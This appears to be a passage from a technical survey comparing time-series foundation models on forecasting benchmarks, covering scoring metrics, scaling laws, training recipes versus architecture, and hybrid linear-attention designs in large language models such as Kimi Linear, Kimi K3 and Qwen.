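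The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores a forecast of the whole range of possible outcomes. In practice, the model forecasts nine quantiles, from the 10% quantile, which demand should stay below 10% of the time, to the 90% quantile, which it should stay below 90% of the time. For quantile *q*, the penalty is *q* times the miss if the outcome is above the forecast and (1 − *q*) times the miss if it is below. If the forecast for the 90% quantile is 100, an outcome of 110 gives a penalty of 9 and an outcome of 90 gives a penalty of 1, so a model does best by setting this quantile at a level that demand rarely exceeds. The CRPS averages these penalties over the nine quantiles and scales them by the size of the series.

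GIFT-Eval, the most widely used benchmark, has 97 test cases from 23 datasets in seven domains, including energy, retail and web traffic. It divides a model's score on each case by the seasonal naive forecast's score, then takes the geometric mean across cases. A result of 0.5 means the model's error is typically half that of the seasonal naive forecast. All the MASE and CRPS figures below are normalised this way.

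Many public datasets have circulated for years and may be in the models' training data. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces the TIME benchmark, which scores models the same way on 98 cases from 50 fresh datasets.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, used 23 tasks from GIFT-Eval to compare the pretrained model TimesFM 2.5 with DLinear and PatchTST from the previous section. They trained DLinear and PatchTST separately on each task, and tested TimesFM 2.5 both zero-shot and after fine-tuning on the same tasks. The table gives the MASE for 96-step forecasts.

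| Model | 96 past steps as input | 512 past steps as input |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| PatchTST | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| TimesFM 2.5, zero-shot | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| TimesFM 2.5, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.75 |

With 512 past steps, the zero-shot model beats both models trained on the task. With 96 steps, it does slightly worse than a forecast that repeats the last season, probably because it has to infer a series' behaviour from the input alone, while PatchTST learned that behaviour in training.

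### The field in autumn 2026

Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) ranked released zero-shot models in September 2026 in *t0*, a report on their own forecaster. The table shows the main designs from their ranking. Some of the training-data figures come from *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025).

| Model | Architecture | Parameters | Training data | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | TIME CRPS |
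|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | decoder-only, plus attention across series | 331 million | over 1 trillion values | 0.456 | 0.667 | 0.536 |
| TiRex-2 | recurrent (xLSTM), plus attention across series | 82.5 million | public and synthetic series | 0.478 | 0.697 | not ranked |
| Chronos-2 | encoder-only | 119 million | public and synthetic series | 0.485 | 0.698 | 0.556 |
| TiRex | recurrent (xLSTM) | 35 million | public and synthetic series | 0.489 | 0.716 | 0.573 |
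| TimesFM 2.5 | decoder-only | 231 million | probably over 100 billion values | 0.490 | 0.705 | 0.567 |
| Moirai 2.0 | decoder-only | 11.4 million | 296 billion values | 0.516 | 0.728 | 0.589 |

TimesFM-3 led the full list on both GIFT-Eval and TIME. IBM's PatchTST-FM came second on GIFT-Eval with a CRPS of 0.467. On 15 October, Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) announced a family of forecasters whose largest member has 209 million parameters, and said it ranks first on GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench.

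Meyer and colleagues' GIFT-Eval table omits two other designs, Timer-S1 and FlowState. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Timer-S1, a mixture-of-experts model, has 8.3 billion parameters, of which 750 million are active at a time. FlowState is a state-space model with equivariance to the sampling rate, so its forecasts should be consistent whether the same process is measured every hour or every 15 minutes. Meyer and colleagues list it only on fev-bench, where a skill score of 40 means that a model's error is typically 40% below that of the seasonal naive forecast. FlowState scored 39.9, compared with 42.6 for TiRex, 42.2 for TimesFM 2.5 and 39.3 for Moirai 2.0. The FlowState checkpoint that Dai and colleagues tested has only 18.5 million parameters.

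### Near ties between very different designs

On GIFT-Eval, the CRPS of Chronos-2 (an encoder-only transformer), TiRex (a recurrent model) and TimesFM 2.5 (a decoder-only transformer) differs by only 1%. TiRex is level with TimesFM 2.5 despite having less than a sixth of the parameters. On TIME, the order of these two reverses, and TimesFM 2.5 is 1% ahead.

The recurrent and state-space models are strong for their size, but so are some small decoder-only transformers. The 22-million-parameter version of Datadog's Toto 2.0, which is decoder-only along time, has a CRPS of 0.496 on GIFT-Eval, less than 2% behind TiRex. The 4-million-parameter version scored 40.7 on fev-bench, slightly above FlowState. The GIFT-Eval CRPS of the decoder-only models in the table ranges from 0.456 to 0.516, a much wider spread than the gap between the different architectures in the middle of the table.

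A benchmark with 97 cases cannot reliably rank models with very similar scores. Meyer and colleagues compared an earlier version of their model, which had a CRPS of 0.494, with Chronos-2, which scored nearly 2% better. Their model still won 43% of the cases, and the 95% interval for that share was 33% to 54%, so an even split was possible.

In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) trained a plain encoder-only transformer, the first version of PatchTST-FM. They also found no statistically significant difference between its GIFT-Eval scores and those of Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 or Timer-S1. The Timer-S1 result is the most striking because that model has 8.3 billion parameters.

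The models' relative performance also varies between kinds of series, which the averages don't show. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), which divides GIFT-Eval into eight groups, TimesFM 2.5 had 5% lower error than Chronos-2 on one group at short horizons and 2–8% higher error on the other seven. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error on six of the eight groups, though its margin was around 1% in several.

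### Why the rankings cannot isolate architecture

A design's clear lead might come from something other than its architecture. Toto 2.0 trained only on Datadog's monitoring data and synthetic series, not on the public series that most of its rivals used. TiRex-2 has separate checkpoints for GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, trained on different data. Training objectives differ too. Chronos-2 trains only on its forecasts for a future window, while a typical decoder-only model trains on a forecast after every patch. The original TimesFM minimised squared error on a single forecast value, whereas later versions predict quantiles, which the CRPS scores.

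Wen and colleagues caution that their comparison measures "the aggregate performance of the final model artifacts", not the architectures by themselves. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026) make the same point in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, a study of five US shares. Pretrained models beat networks trained from scratch on eight of their ten tasks, but that lead reflects the pretraining data as well as the architecture. Few of the pretrained models reliably beat a forecast of no change.

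#### Test data in the training set

If a model has trained on the test series, or on closely related ones, its score overstates how well it forecasts new data. The original TimesFM trained on the Electricity, Traffic and Weather datasets, so Das and colleagues left these out of their evaluation. GIFT-Eval comes with a separate collection for pretraining, but model builders can still add data that overlaps with the test data.

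To measure the effect of such leakage, Wen and colleagues deliberately trained one version of their model on augmented series, some of which came from datasets that appear in 23 of the 97 test cases. This version had the best MASE and CRPS in their comparison, and they did not count it as zero-shot. The fev-bench rules instead replace a model's score with that of an older model, Chronos-Bolt, on any task whose data the developers declare as training data. This works only if developers declare all the overlapping data.

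TIME should be cleaner because its datasets are recent, but it has another source of unfairness. *TS-ICL* (2026) points out that Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai also use the histories of related series when they forecast on TIME, while other models use only the series being forecast.

#### Simple patterns that pretrained models miss

A high rank does not mean that a model has learned the structure that designers used to build in. Stein (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on artificial series with plain trends and cycles, which should be trivial to forecast almost perfectly. The models often fell short, and Stein suggests that they may lack the inductive biases for these patterns. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 improved its forecasts for some patterns but worsened them for others.

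Khwaja and colleagues report a similar limit for Toto 2.0. Even their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, lost some of the pattern when it forecast a mixture of regular cycles 8,192 steps ahead. A properly fitted seasonal model would continue the cycles cleanly.

### A scaling law fitted to 21 finished models

Dai and colleagues tried to measure how much size matters across this mixed field. They took 21 released checkpoints, with between 4 million and 2.5 billion parameters, and ran them on 23 GIFT-Eval tasks with different input lengths and horizons. They then fitted this equation to the results, using natural logarithms:

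log *R* = 0.966 + 0.0429 log *H* − 0.362 log *L* − 0.00185 log *N* log *L* + 0.0222 (log *L*)²

*R* is the normalised MASE, *H* is the number of steps to forecast, *L* is the number of past steps in the input and *N* is the number of active parameters in millions. For a model with 100 million parameters, 4,096 past steps and a 96-step horizon, the equation gives *R* = 0.68, an error 32% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's.

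Extra parameters help more when the model has more history, because the formula includes a term that multiplies log *N* by log *L*. With 4,096 past steps, log *L* is 8.32, so the error is proportional to *N* to the power −0.00185 × 8.32, or about −0.015. Doubling the parameters lowers the error by about 1.1%, and increasing them tenfold lowers it by about 3.5%.

A small gap between two designs can therefore correspond to a large difference in size. By this equation, a model would need about seven times the parameters (nearly three doublings) to make up a 3% gap, and about 28 times (nearly five doublings) to make up a 5% gap. Longer inputs can improve accuracy without adding parameters. For the 100-million-parameter model, going from 1,024 to 4,096 past steps lowers the predicted error by 4.3%, more than a tenfold increase in parameters does. The benefit runs out at about 4,200 steps.

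#### How firm the effect of size is

The 95% interval for the size term implies that doubling size at 4,096 steps lowers the error by 0.5% to 1.8%, so a 3% gap could be equivalent to fewer than two doublings or almost six.

Dai and colleagues also fitted the equation without the size term, and it predicted the results about as well. Its average error was 10.0% on the fitted points, against 10.1% for the full equation, and 13.0% on public GIFT-Eval scores, against 12.8%. Their best evidence for the full equation comes from refitting it without any of Toto 2.0's five checkpoints. The refitted equation predicted Toto 2.0's average score at each size to within 1.1% at 2,048 past steps and 1.5% at 4,096. On Toto 2.0's individual results, before averaging over horizons, the typical error was still 11.5%.

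#### Why the law cannot separate designs

The equation has no term for architecture, so it predicts the same error for a recurrent model and a decoder-only transformer with the same size, input and horizon. Any real difference between them ends up in the equation's residual, together with differences in training data and objective. The estimate of the size effect comes from only four model families with several sizes each, all of them transformers. TiRex and FlowState did not contribute to it, so the equation gives no evidence on whether recurrent or state-space forecasters improve faster or slower with size than transformers.

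It can still be used to roughly test the claim that some designs are strong for their size. The next table shows the difference between each model's MASE on GIFT-Eval and that of TimesFM 2.5, alongside the difference that the equation predicts from size alone at 4,096 past steps. Negative numbers mean lower error than TimesFM 2.5.

| Model | Active parameters | Predicted from size | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
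| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | −0.8% | −5.4% |
| Chronos-2 | 119 million | +0.8% | −1.0% |
| TiRex-2 | 38 million | +2.6% | −1.1% |
| TiRex | 35 million | +2.7% | +1.5% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 11 million | +4.5% | +3.3% |

TiRex does about 1% better than its size predicts, and so does Moirai 2.0, which is a decoder-only transformer. The models that do best relative to what their size predicts are TimesFM-3, which is mainly decoder-only, and TiRex-2, which is mainly recurrent. They are also the newest models in the table, so better data and training methods could explain their lead as easily as architecture.

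The comparison is rough because many GIFT-Eval series are shorter than 4,096 steps, and all of these differences are smaller than the equation's typical error of about 10%.

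## Forecasting models retrained under one recipe

Researchers can compare architectures directly by training them on the same data with the same settings, whereas a leaderboard compares whole models. Wen and colleagues did this with PatchTST-FM. They built a good training recipe around a plain encoder-only transformer, then swapped other architectures into it.

### A plain encoder trained on public and synthetic data

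PatchTST-FM has 20 standard transformer layers of width 1,024 and about 260 million parameters. It accepts up to 8,192 past values, cuts them into 512 patches of 16 values, and forecasts 99 quantiles for every time step. Apart from the patches, its only special treatment of time series is scaling, which subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and then compresses extreme values.

The training data came from three sources. A public collection made to accompany GIFT-Eval supplied 4.5 million real series with about 230 billion values. A generator of artificial periodic series supplied another 10 million. The researchers made the third source by randomly mixing real series, and they produced two versions of it. The "clean" version had 4 million series and no overlap with the benchmark. The "leaky" version had 10 million and deliberately overlapped with 23 of the test cases.

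Training on the leaky set lowered MASE on GIFT-Eval from 0.712 to 0.696 and CRPS from 0.483 to 0.480. On the 74 cases without overlap, the advantage shrank on MASE and reversed slightly on CRPS, so some of the gain came from exposure to the test domains. But the leaky version also had 1.4% lower MASE on the TIME benchmark, whose data neither version had trained on. This suggests that more varied training data also helped. The experiment cannot separate these effects because the two sets differ in size, variety and overlap.

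### How the paired bootstrap works

The researchers tested PatchTST-FM's tie with Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and Timer-S1 using a paired bootstrap, which estimates how much a comparison depends on the particular test cases in a benchmark. They used the clean version and proceeded as follows:

1. Take the two models' normalised GIFT-Eval scores and compute their ratio.
2. Group the cases that share a dataset and sampling frequency, because their results are not independent. GIFT-Eval has 34 groups with one forecast horizon and 21 groups with three.
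3. Draw 34 groups of the one-horizon kind and 21 of the three-horizon kind at random, with replacement, so that some groups appear several times and others not at all. Compute the ratio again on this draw.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the ratios form the confidence interval.

Both models are scored on the same draw, which makes the test paired. If a draw contains many hard datasets, both errors rise and their ratio changes little.

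PatchTST-FM's CRPS was 0.995 times that of Chronos-2 (interval 0.965 to 1.022), 0.985 times that of TimesFM 2.5 (0.958 to 1.012) and 0.995 times that of Timer-S1 (0.963 to 1.031). All three intervals include 1, as do the three for MASE.

This tie is loose, since PatchTST-FM could be 4% worse than Chronos-2 (the MASE interval runs from 0.987 to 1.041). In the equation that Dai and colleagues fitted to released models, even a 3% gap corresponds to about a sevenfold difference in parameters.

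The bootstrap also leaves out variation between training runs, because it resamples only test cases. When Wen and colleagues later retrained the clean configuration on different chips, its CRPS was 0.487 instead of 0.483 and its MASE was 0.719 instead of 0.712. These differences of about 1% are the one hint of how large that variation is, and they are as large as some of the effects in the study, including most of the leaky set's advantage on TIME.

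### Contiguous masking, step by step

An encoder-only model cannot learn by predicting the next patch, because every position can attend to later ones. It learns by filling in values that the training program has hidden. PatchTST-FM uses contiguous masking, a method from the recurrent forecaster TiRex, which hides long blocks instead of scattered patches:

1. Cut a window of random length, up to 8,192 values, from a series and divide it into patches of 16.
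2. Pick starting points at random and hide eight consecutive patches, or 128 values, from each. In a full window there are 25 such blocks, which hide close to 40% of it.
3. In half of the examples, also hide a stretch of up to 32 patches at the end, so that the task resembles a forecast.
4. Compute the mean and standard deviation from the visible values only, since statistics that included the hidden values would give away part of the answer.
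5. Predict all the hidden values in one pass, and train on the errors at those positions.

To forecast, the model adds hidden patches after the end of the series and fills them in the same way.

For short series, the blocks shrink to about a quarter of the patches. Two weeks of hourly electricity demand is 21 patches, so the training program hides one block of six, and the model has to reconstruct four days of demand. If the program hid a single 16-hour patch, the model could reconstruct much of it by interpolating between the values on either side.

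Blocks of eight patches gave a CRPS of 0.480, against 0.514 for scattered single patches. Blocks of four achieved most of that gain, with a CRPS of 0.482. But block size also affects the length of the hidden stretch at the end, which can be up to four blocks long. The scattered version therefore trained on final stretches of at most 64 values instead of 512, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

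### Four architectures in the same recipe

Wen and colleagues then trained four small models on the clean data, each for 100,000 steps with the same context length and batch size. All four use PatchTST-FM's patches and scaling but differ in how information moves between patches.

| Architecture | How information moves between patches | Parameters | CRPS | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoder-only transformer | attention | 33 million | 0.509 | 0.731 |
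| MLP-Mixer | a small network applied across the patch positions | 30 million | 0.518 | 0.745 |
| Bidirectional Mamba-2 | two state-space passes, one in each direction | 37 million | 0.518 | 0.755 |
| Convolutional network | filters 31 patches wide in the first block, narrowing to 3 in the last | 30 million | 0.555 | 0.791 |

The transformer leads MLP-Mixer and Mamba-2 by 0.009 in CRPS, only about twice the difference between the two runs of the clean configuration. The lead is probably real, but it is not certain because each architecture was run only once. The models have similar numbers of parameters but were not matched on training compute, so a comparison per operation or per hour could come out differently.

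The convolutional network's deficit is too large to be noise, but a convolutional network with a longer reach might have done better. With the filter widths in the table, this network's output at any patch depends on at most 82 patches to either side, so a forecast can use at most the last 1,312 values, about a sixth of the window.

The Mamba-2 model stacked state-space layers without the feed-forward layers that designers usually add. TiRex, a recurrent model of similar size trained with its own recipe, has a CRPS 4% lower than the plain transformer's. So the experiment shows only that this Mamba-2 model was slightly worse under a recipe built for a transformer, not that recurrent forecasters are worse at this size.

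### Recipe against architecture

The next table sets the architecture effects beside the effects of other choices in the same study.

| Change | CRPS before | CRPS after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add synthetic and mixed series to the real data | 0.542 | 0.483 | −11% |
| Replace the convolutional network with the transformer | 0.555 | 0.509 | −8% |
| Hide blocks of eight patches instead of single ones | 0.514 | 0.480 | −7% |
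| Increase the transformer from 33 to 260 million parameters | 0.509 | 0.483 | −5% |
| Lengthen the context from 2,048 to 8,192 values | 0.500 | 0.480 | −4% |
| Replace Mamba-2 or MLP-Mixer with the transformer | 0.518 | 0.509 | −2% |
| Hide 40% of the window instead of 20% | 0.484 | 0.480 | −1% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The researchers tested masking and context length on the full-size model with the leaky data, but tested the architectures on small models with the clean data. Because of the leak, the masking and context rows are not zero-shot results, and a small model might respond differently to changes in masking or context length.

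With that caveat, a developer who chose the wrong masking or the wrong data would have lost three to six times as much as one who chose Mamba-2 over attention. This supports the view that the recipe explains much of the leaderboard performance credited to architecture. It does not support the claim that architecture stops mattering with scale, because the other three architectures were trained at only one size.

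### Encoder-only and decoder-only at 255 million parameters

PatchTST-FM is a plain transformer, but it isn't decoder-only. In *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), Yehya, Pantea and colleagues retrained its design alongside a decoder-only transformer modelled on TimesFM and the first version of Toto. Both models had about 255 million parameters and trained on the same data for 100,000 steps. The team ran most configurations with several random seeds.

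The encoder-only model was the most accurate overall, and with 2,048 past values it did best with the smallest patches tested, 8 values each. The decoder-only model did best with patches of 64 and got worse with smaller or larger ones. It forecasts one patch per round, so a 720-step forecast takes 45 rounds with patches of 16 and 12 with patches of 64. Errors that build up from round to round probably explain why it needed larger patches and why the best patch size grew with the horizon.

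Smaller patches also mean longer sequences and more computation. The best decoder-only model used about an eighth of the training compute of the best encoder-only one and remained competitive with it. Yehya and colleagues matched training steps, not compute, and they acknowledge that matching compute could change the results. The two models also differ in scaling, position encoding and output layer, so the attention mask may not be the only cause of the gap. The study tested only one model size, so it cannot show whether the gap shrinks with scale.

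### Toto 2.0: one recipe at five sizes

Contiguous masking also works in a causal model. Datadog's Toto 2.0 uses causal attention along time, plus some attention across related series. During training, it predicts each hidden block from earlier values only, so every block is a short forecasting task. PatchTST-FM can also use the values after the block. At prediction time, Toto 2.0 fills the whole horizon in one pass.

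#### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

Khwaja and colleagues wanted to use the same training settings for all five model sizes, from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. This is difficult because the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can change by a factor of ten as a network gets wider.

Each unit in a layer adds up contributions from all the units in the previous layer. If training moves every weight by the same amount in a helpful direction, the changes add up, so a unit with 2,048 inputs shifts eight times as far as one with 256. A learning rate that suits the narrow network can therefore make the wide one unstable.

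The researchers removed this dependence with u-μP, a method that rescales the weights and their updates. In a layer with *n* inputs, the network uses each stored weight multiplied by a factor proportional to 1/√*n*, and u-μP multiplies each update to the stored weight by another such factor. Each weight the network uses therefore changes by an amount proportional to 1/*n* per step, so the *n* changes add up to about the same total at any width. The first factor also keeps the layer's initial output about the same size at any width, because a sum of *n* independent random terms grows with √*n*.

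They could therefore search for good settings on a model of only 10 million parameters (width 256, 12 layers), where each training run took a few hours. They tuned the architecture and masking first, then the data mixture, the optimiser and the final decay of the learning rate. The search excluded public data and ended with a mixture of 42.5% monitoring data from Datadog itself and 57.5% synthetic series. They then used the same settings for every size. The method does not guarantee that the best weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training, also carries over to other sizes.

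#### What the five sizes achieved

A model's CRPS rank is its average position when the leaderboard's entries are ordered by CRPS on each test case, so lower is better. BOOM is Datadog's own benchmark of monitoring data.

| Parameters | Width | Layers | Training steps | Training data (values) | GIFT-Eval CRPS rank | BOOM CRPS rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 256 | 4 | 400,000 | 3.4 trillion | above 26.8 | 7.17 |
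| 22 million | 512 | 6 | 400,000 | 3.4 trillion | 26.8 | 5.53 |
| 313 million | 1,024 | 24 | 600,500 | 5.0 trillion | 21.4 | 4.26 |
| 1 billion | 1,536 | 36 | 600,500 | 5.0 trillion | 21.1 | 3.96 |
| 2.5 billion | 2,048 | 48 | 600,500 | 5.0 trillion | 20.3 | 3.88 |

Rank improves with each increase in model size on both benchmarks. In the one inversion on TIME, the 313-million-parameter model beats the 1-billion-parameter model on CRPS rank and MASE rank. The smaller model also has the best MASE of the family.

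This is good evidence that a mostly causal transformer keeps improving up to 2.5 billion parameters, but the table overstates how much of the improvement comes from size. The largest gain, 5.4 places on GIFT-Eval, came between 22 and 313 million parameters, where the training data also grew by half. Going from 313 million to 2.5 billion parameters on the same data gained 1.1 places. Khwaja and colleagues report that the two small models had converged by 400,000 steps, which would make the difference in data less important.

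Ranks also depend on which other models are on the leaderboard, and we cannot fit a scaling exponent to them. The researchers did not scale a rival architecture alongside Toto 2.0. Their charts compare it with other model families whose larger versions sometimes do worse than the smaller ones, but those families used different training recipes.

### Rival architectures at many sizes

PatchTST-FM compares several architectures at one size, while Toto 2.0 covers several sizes of one architecture. To find out whether the gap between a plain and a specialised forecaster closes as models grow, researchers have to vary both architecture and size under one recipe, which some studies have come close to doing.

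Two early studies compared only transformers. Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models*, found that decoder-only forecasters follow power laws in parameters, data and compute, and that the number of attention heads and the ratio of width to depth mattered little. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, trained encoder-only and decoder-only transformers with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters on the same 17 billion values. The two designs scaled almost identically, though the encoder-only models did slightly better on data similar to their training data.

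Yao and colleagues also retrained Moirai, an encoder-only transformer with extra parts designed for forecasting. These parts improved forecasts on data from the training datasets but seemed to slow improvement with size on new datasets, which resembles version (b) of the claim. Both studies used far fewer values than Toto 2.0.

#### Weather models

Weather forecasting has a broader comparison, although none of its models is a plain transformer. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares five specialised models, each trained at several sizes on the same record of global weather from 1979 to 2020. Loss fell as a power of the amount of training data, with exponents ranging from 0.34 for SFNO, which works with frequencies on a sphere, to 0.51 for Aurora, a transformer with attention in local windows. Halving the loss therefore takes about eight times the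 data for SFNO and four times for Aurora.

GraphCast, which passes messages along a mesh of points on the globe, had the lowest loss after 30 terabytes of training data, but Aurora was ahead at 100 terabytes. Architecture therefore affected both how fast the models improved and how they ranked.

Pangu uses the same kind of windowed attention as Aurora but had an exponent of only 0.43, so two models in one family differ about as much as some models from different families. Yu and colleagues chose learning rates mainly for stability, so better tuning might change the ranking. The gap in hardware efficiency is even wider, with Aurora running at 37% of the chip's peak speed and GraphCast at 1%.

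#### Three recurrent designs from 1 to 80 million parameters

Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing test in *On Subquadratic Architectures*. They kept TiRex's training recipe and changed only the layers that carry information through time, using xLSTM, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. The table gives the CRPS on GIFT-Eval at each size.

| Architecture | 1 million | 4 million | 10 million | 40 million | 80 million |
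|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | 0.527 | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.496 | 0.485 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.609 | 0.566 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.502 |
| Gated DeltaNet, state can change sign | 0.541 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.496 | 0.489 |

The worst model's CRPS is 16% higher than the best one's at 1 million parameters and 4% higher at 80 million. Scores also converge as models approach a shared error floor, so it helps to compare how many parameters models need to reach the same score. By interpolation, Mamba-2 needs about eight times as many parameters to match a 1-million-parameter xLSTM, about twice as many to match one with 10 million and about 1.2 times as many to match one with 40 million. At 80 million, Mamba-2 is slightly ahead. The gap in size also shrinks, so the floor alone does not explain the convergence.

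A small change within one architecture also helped less in larger models. Letting Gated DeltaNet's state flip its sign from one step to the next lowered the CRPS by 11% at 1 million parameters and by 3% at 80 million.

This is the best evidence in forecasting that differences between architectures fade with scale, but it has gaps. The recipe was developed for an xLSTM model, and the team includes developers of xLSTM, so the small-scale lead may partly reflect tuning. Hartl and colleagues report no spread across random seeds for these models, so the 0.005 lead at 80 million parameters could be noise. Most importantly, they trained no transformer at any of the five sizes, so we can't tell whether a plain one would start behind these designs or, if it did, whether it would catch up by 80 million parameters.

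## What the architectures of deployed language models show

Before a company commits to a large training run, its researchers test designs privately, often at sizes that no published sweep covers. The architecture of the released model is therefore indirect evidence about what works at scale. But the choice also depends on the developer's need to serve the model cheaply, meet deadlines and use the software it already has.

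### Decoder-only, but seldom plain

Openly released language models have kept the decoder-only layout but changed much of what goes inside it. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the attention in 58 releases since 2022, counting a release as a hybrid if it combines different kinds of attention or recurrence. Hybrids made up none of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026 up to 22 September. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, picked the releases by hand, and many come from the same few families, so the counts show a trend but not market share.

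They also list the designs of 11 open-weight models that ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's index on 22 September 2026. Ten of the 11 are mixture-of-experts models. Ten also use a mechanism that needs less compute than ordinary attention in most or all of their layers, and in five of those the mechanism is linear attention. The exception, K2-Horizon, uses ordinary attention throughout. All 11 keep some layers that can look up individual past tokens, as one would expect from the proofs about fixed-size states.

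Sparse experts save computation in the feed-forward layers. MiniMax's M2, released in October 2025, has 256 small feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer, and a learned router sends each token to 8 of them. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters but uses only 9.8 billion, about 4%, for each token.

The technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares two models with the same total parameters, active parameters and training tokens. One used 2 of 32 large experts for each token, and the other used 8 of 128 small ones. The model with smaller experts scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (24.1 against 19.6), and on HumanEval, a programming test (32.5 against 29.7). HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain there is four or five problems. Three other scores were higher by less than a point.

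More efficient attention mainly saves memory and time on long texts. Ordinary attention stores keys and values for every token, so the store grows with the text. M2's 48 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, which cuts the store to a sixth. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the stored keys and values. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and linear attention replaces the growing store with a fixed-size state.

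### Kimi Linear: a small gain in training and a large one in serving

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, describe a hybrid from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. It has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, and three layers of linear attention for each layer of latent attention. The linear layer updates its state, a matrix *S*, at every token:

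*S*(new) = (I − β*kk*ᵀ) *D* *S*(old) + β*kv*ᵀ

Here *k* and *v* are the new token's key and value, and *D* holds forgetting rates between 0 and 1. Multiplying by *D* scales down the old contents. The bracket removes what the state holds under the key *k*, and the last term writes *v* there. β sets the strength of both the erasing and the writing. If β is 1 and *k* has length 1, querying with *k* immediately afterwards returns exactly *v*. Gated DeltaNet, the layer in Olmo Hybrid, uses one forgetting rate for a whole attention head, whereas Moonshot's version uses a separate rate for each feature.

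Zhang and colleagues trained the hybrid and a version with latent attention in every layer on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, with the same parameter count and recipe.

| Measure | Latent attention in every layer | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| MATH | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlus, a programming test | 59.5 | 60.2 |
| Average of long-context tests at 128,000 tokens | 52.2 | 54.5 |
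| Time per output token at 1 million tokens of context | 11.48 ms | 1.84 ms |

After instruction tuning, the hybrid was still ahead on most tests but 1.6 points behind on EvalPlus. The researchers ran each design once at this scale, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The sixfold speedup comes partly from running bigger batches. Three quarters of the layers no longer need a cache that grows with the length of the text, so the server can fit more requests in memory. With one request at a time, the speedup at a million tokens was about 2.2 times. Both designs took about the same time to read prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but the hybrid was 2.9 times faster at a million.

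The saving in training was much smaller. Zhang and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of five sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters. With compute *C* in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs, the curves were:

- latent attention in every layer: 2.3092 × C^(−0.0536)
- Kimi Linear: 2.2879 × C^(−0.0527)

They report that the hybrid uses compute 1.16 times as efficiently as the baseline. They tuned the learning rate and other settings for the baseline and reused them for the hybrid, so tuning them for the hybrid might widen its lead.

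The hybrid also has a slightly smaller exponent, so the fitted curves, if extrapolated, cross near 30,000 units, or about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOPs, after which the baseline has the lower loss. This estimate is very uncertain because the sweep covered less than a tenfold range of compute and the crossing lies about 2,000 times beyond its largest run. But flagship models do train at that scale, so it matters whether the hybrid still has the lower loss there.

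### Kimi K3: the same design at 2.8 trillion parameters

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active per token. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention and 24 use latent attention, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls the model essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear.

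A model of this size passes the predicted crossing after roughly 4 trillion training tokens, and MiniMax used 29 trillion for the much smaller M2. Moonshot still chose the hybrid, either because its private experiments showed no crossing or because it accepted a slightly higher loss in exchange for cheaper serving. The release does not show which.

K3, which has linear attention in three quarters of its layers, came close to the best models of its time. Moonshot AI's release post, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of the other models in the comparison. On AA-Briefcase, an outside test of office work by AI agents, it came second only to Fable 5, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

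Moonshot reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its previous model, K2, but that figure also includes the effects of sparser experts, new data and a new training recipe, so how much the linear attention contributed is unknown.

K3 also lets layers attend to the outputs of earlier layers, which Moonshot calls attention residuals. A modification of the same name was among the failures in Zhao and colleagues' untuned tests, though the implementations may differ.

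### Qwen: the same kind of hybrid, release after release

Alibaba's Qwen models began combining linear attention with ordinary attention in Qwen3-Next. Tan and colleagues find the same combination in Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and two of the Qwen3.8 models, one of which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The two Qwen3.8 models have three Gated DeltaNet layers for each ordinary attention layer. A third, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, keeps the Gated DeltaNet layers and makes the remaining attention sparse. Repeated use is better evidence than one release, because Alibaba could have returned to ordinary attention alone after seeing how Qwen3-Next performed.

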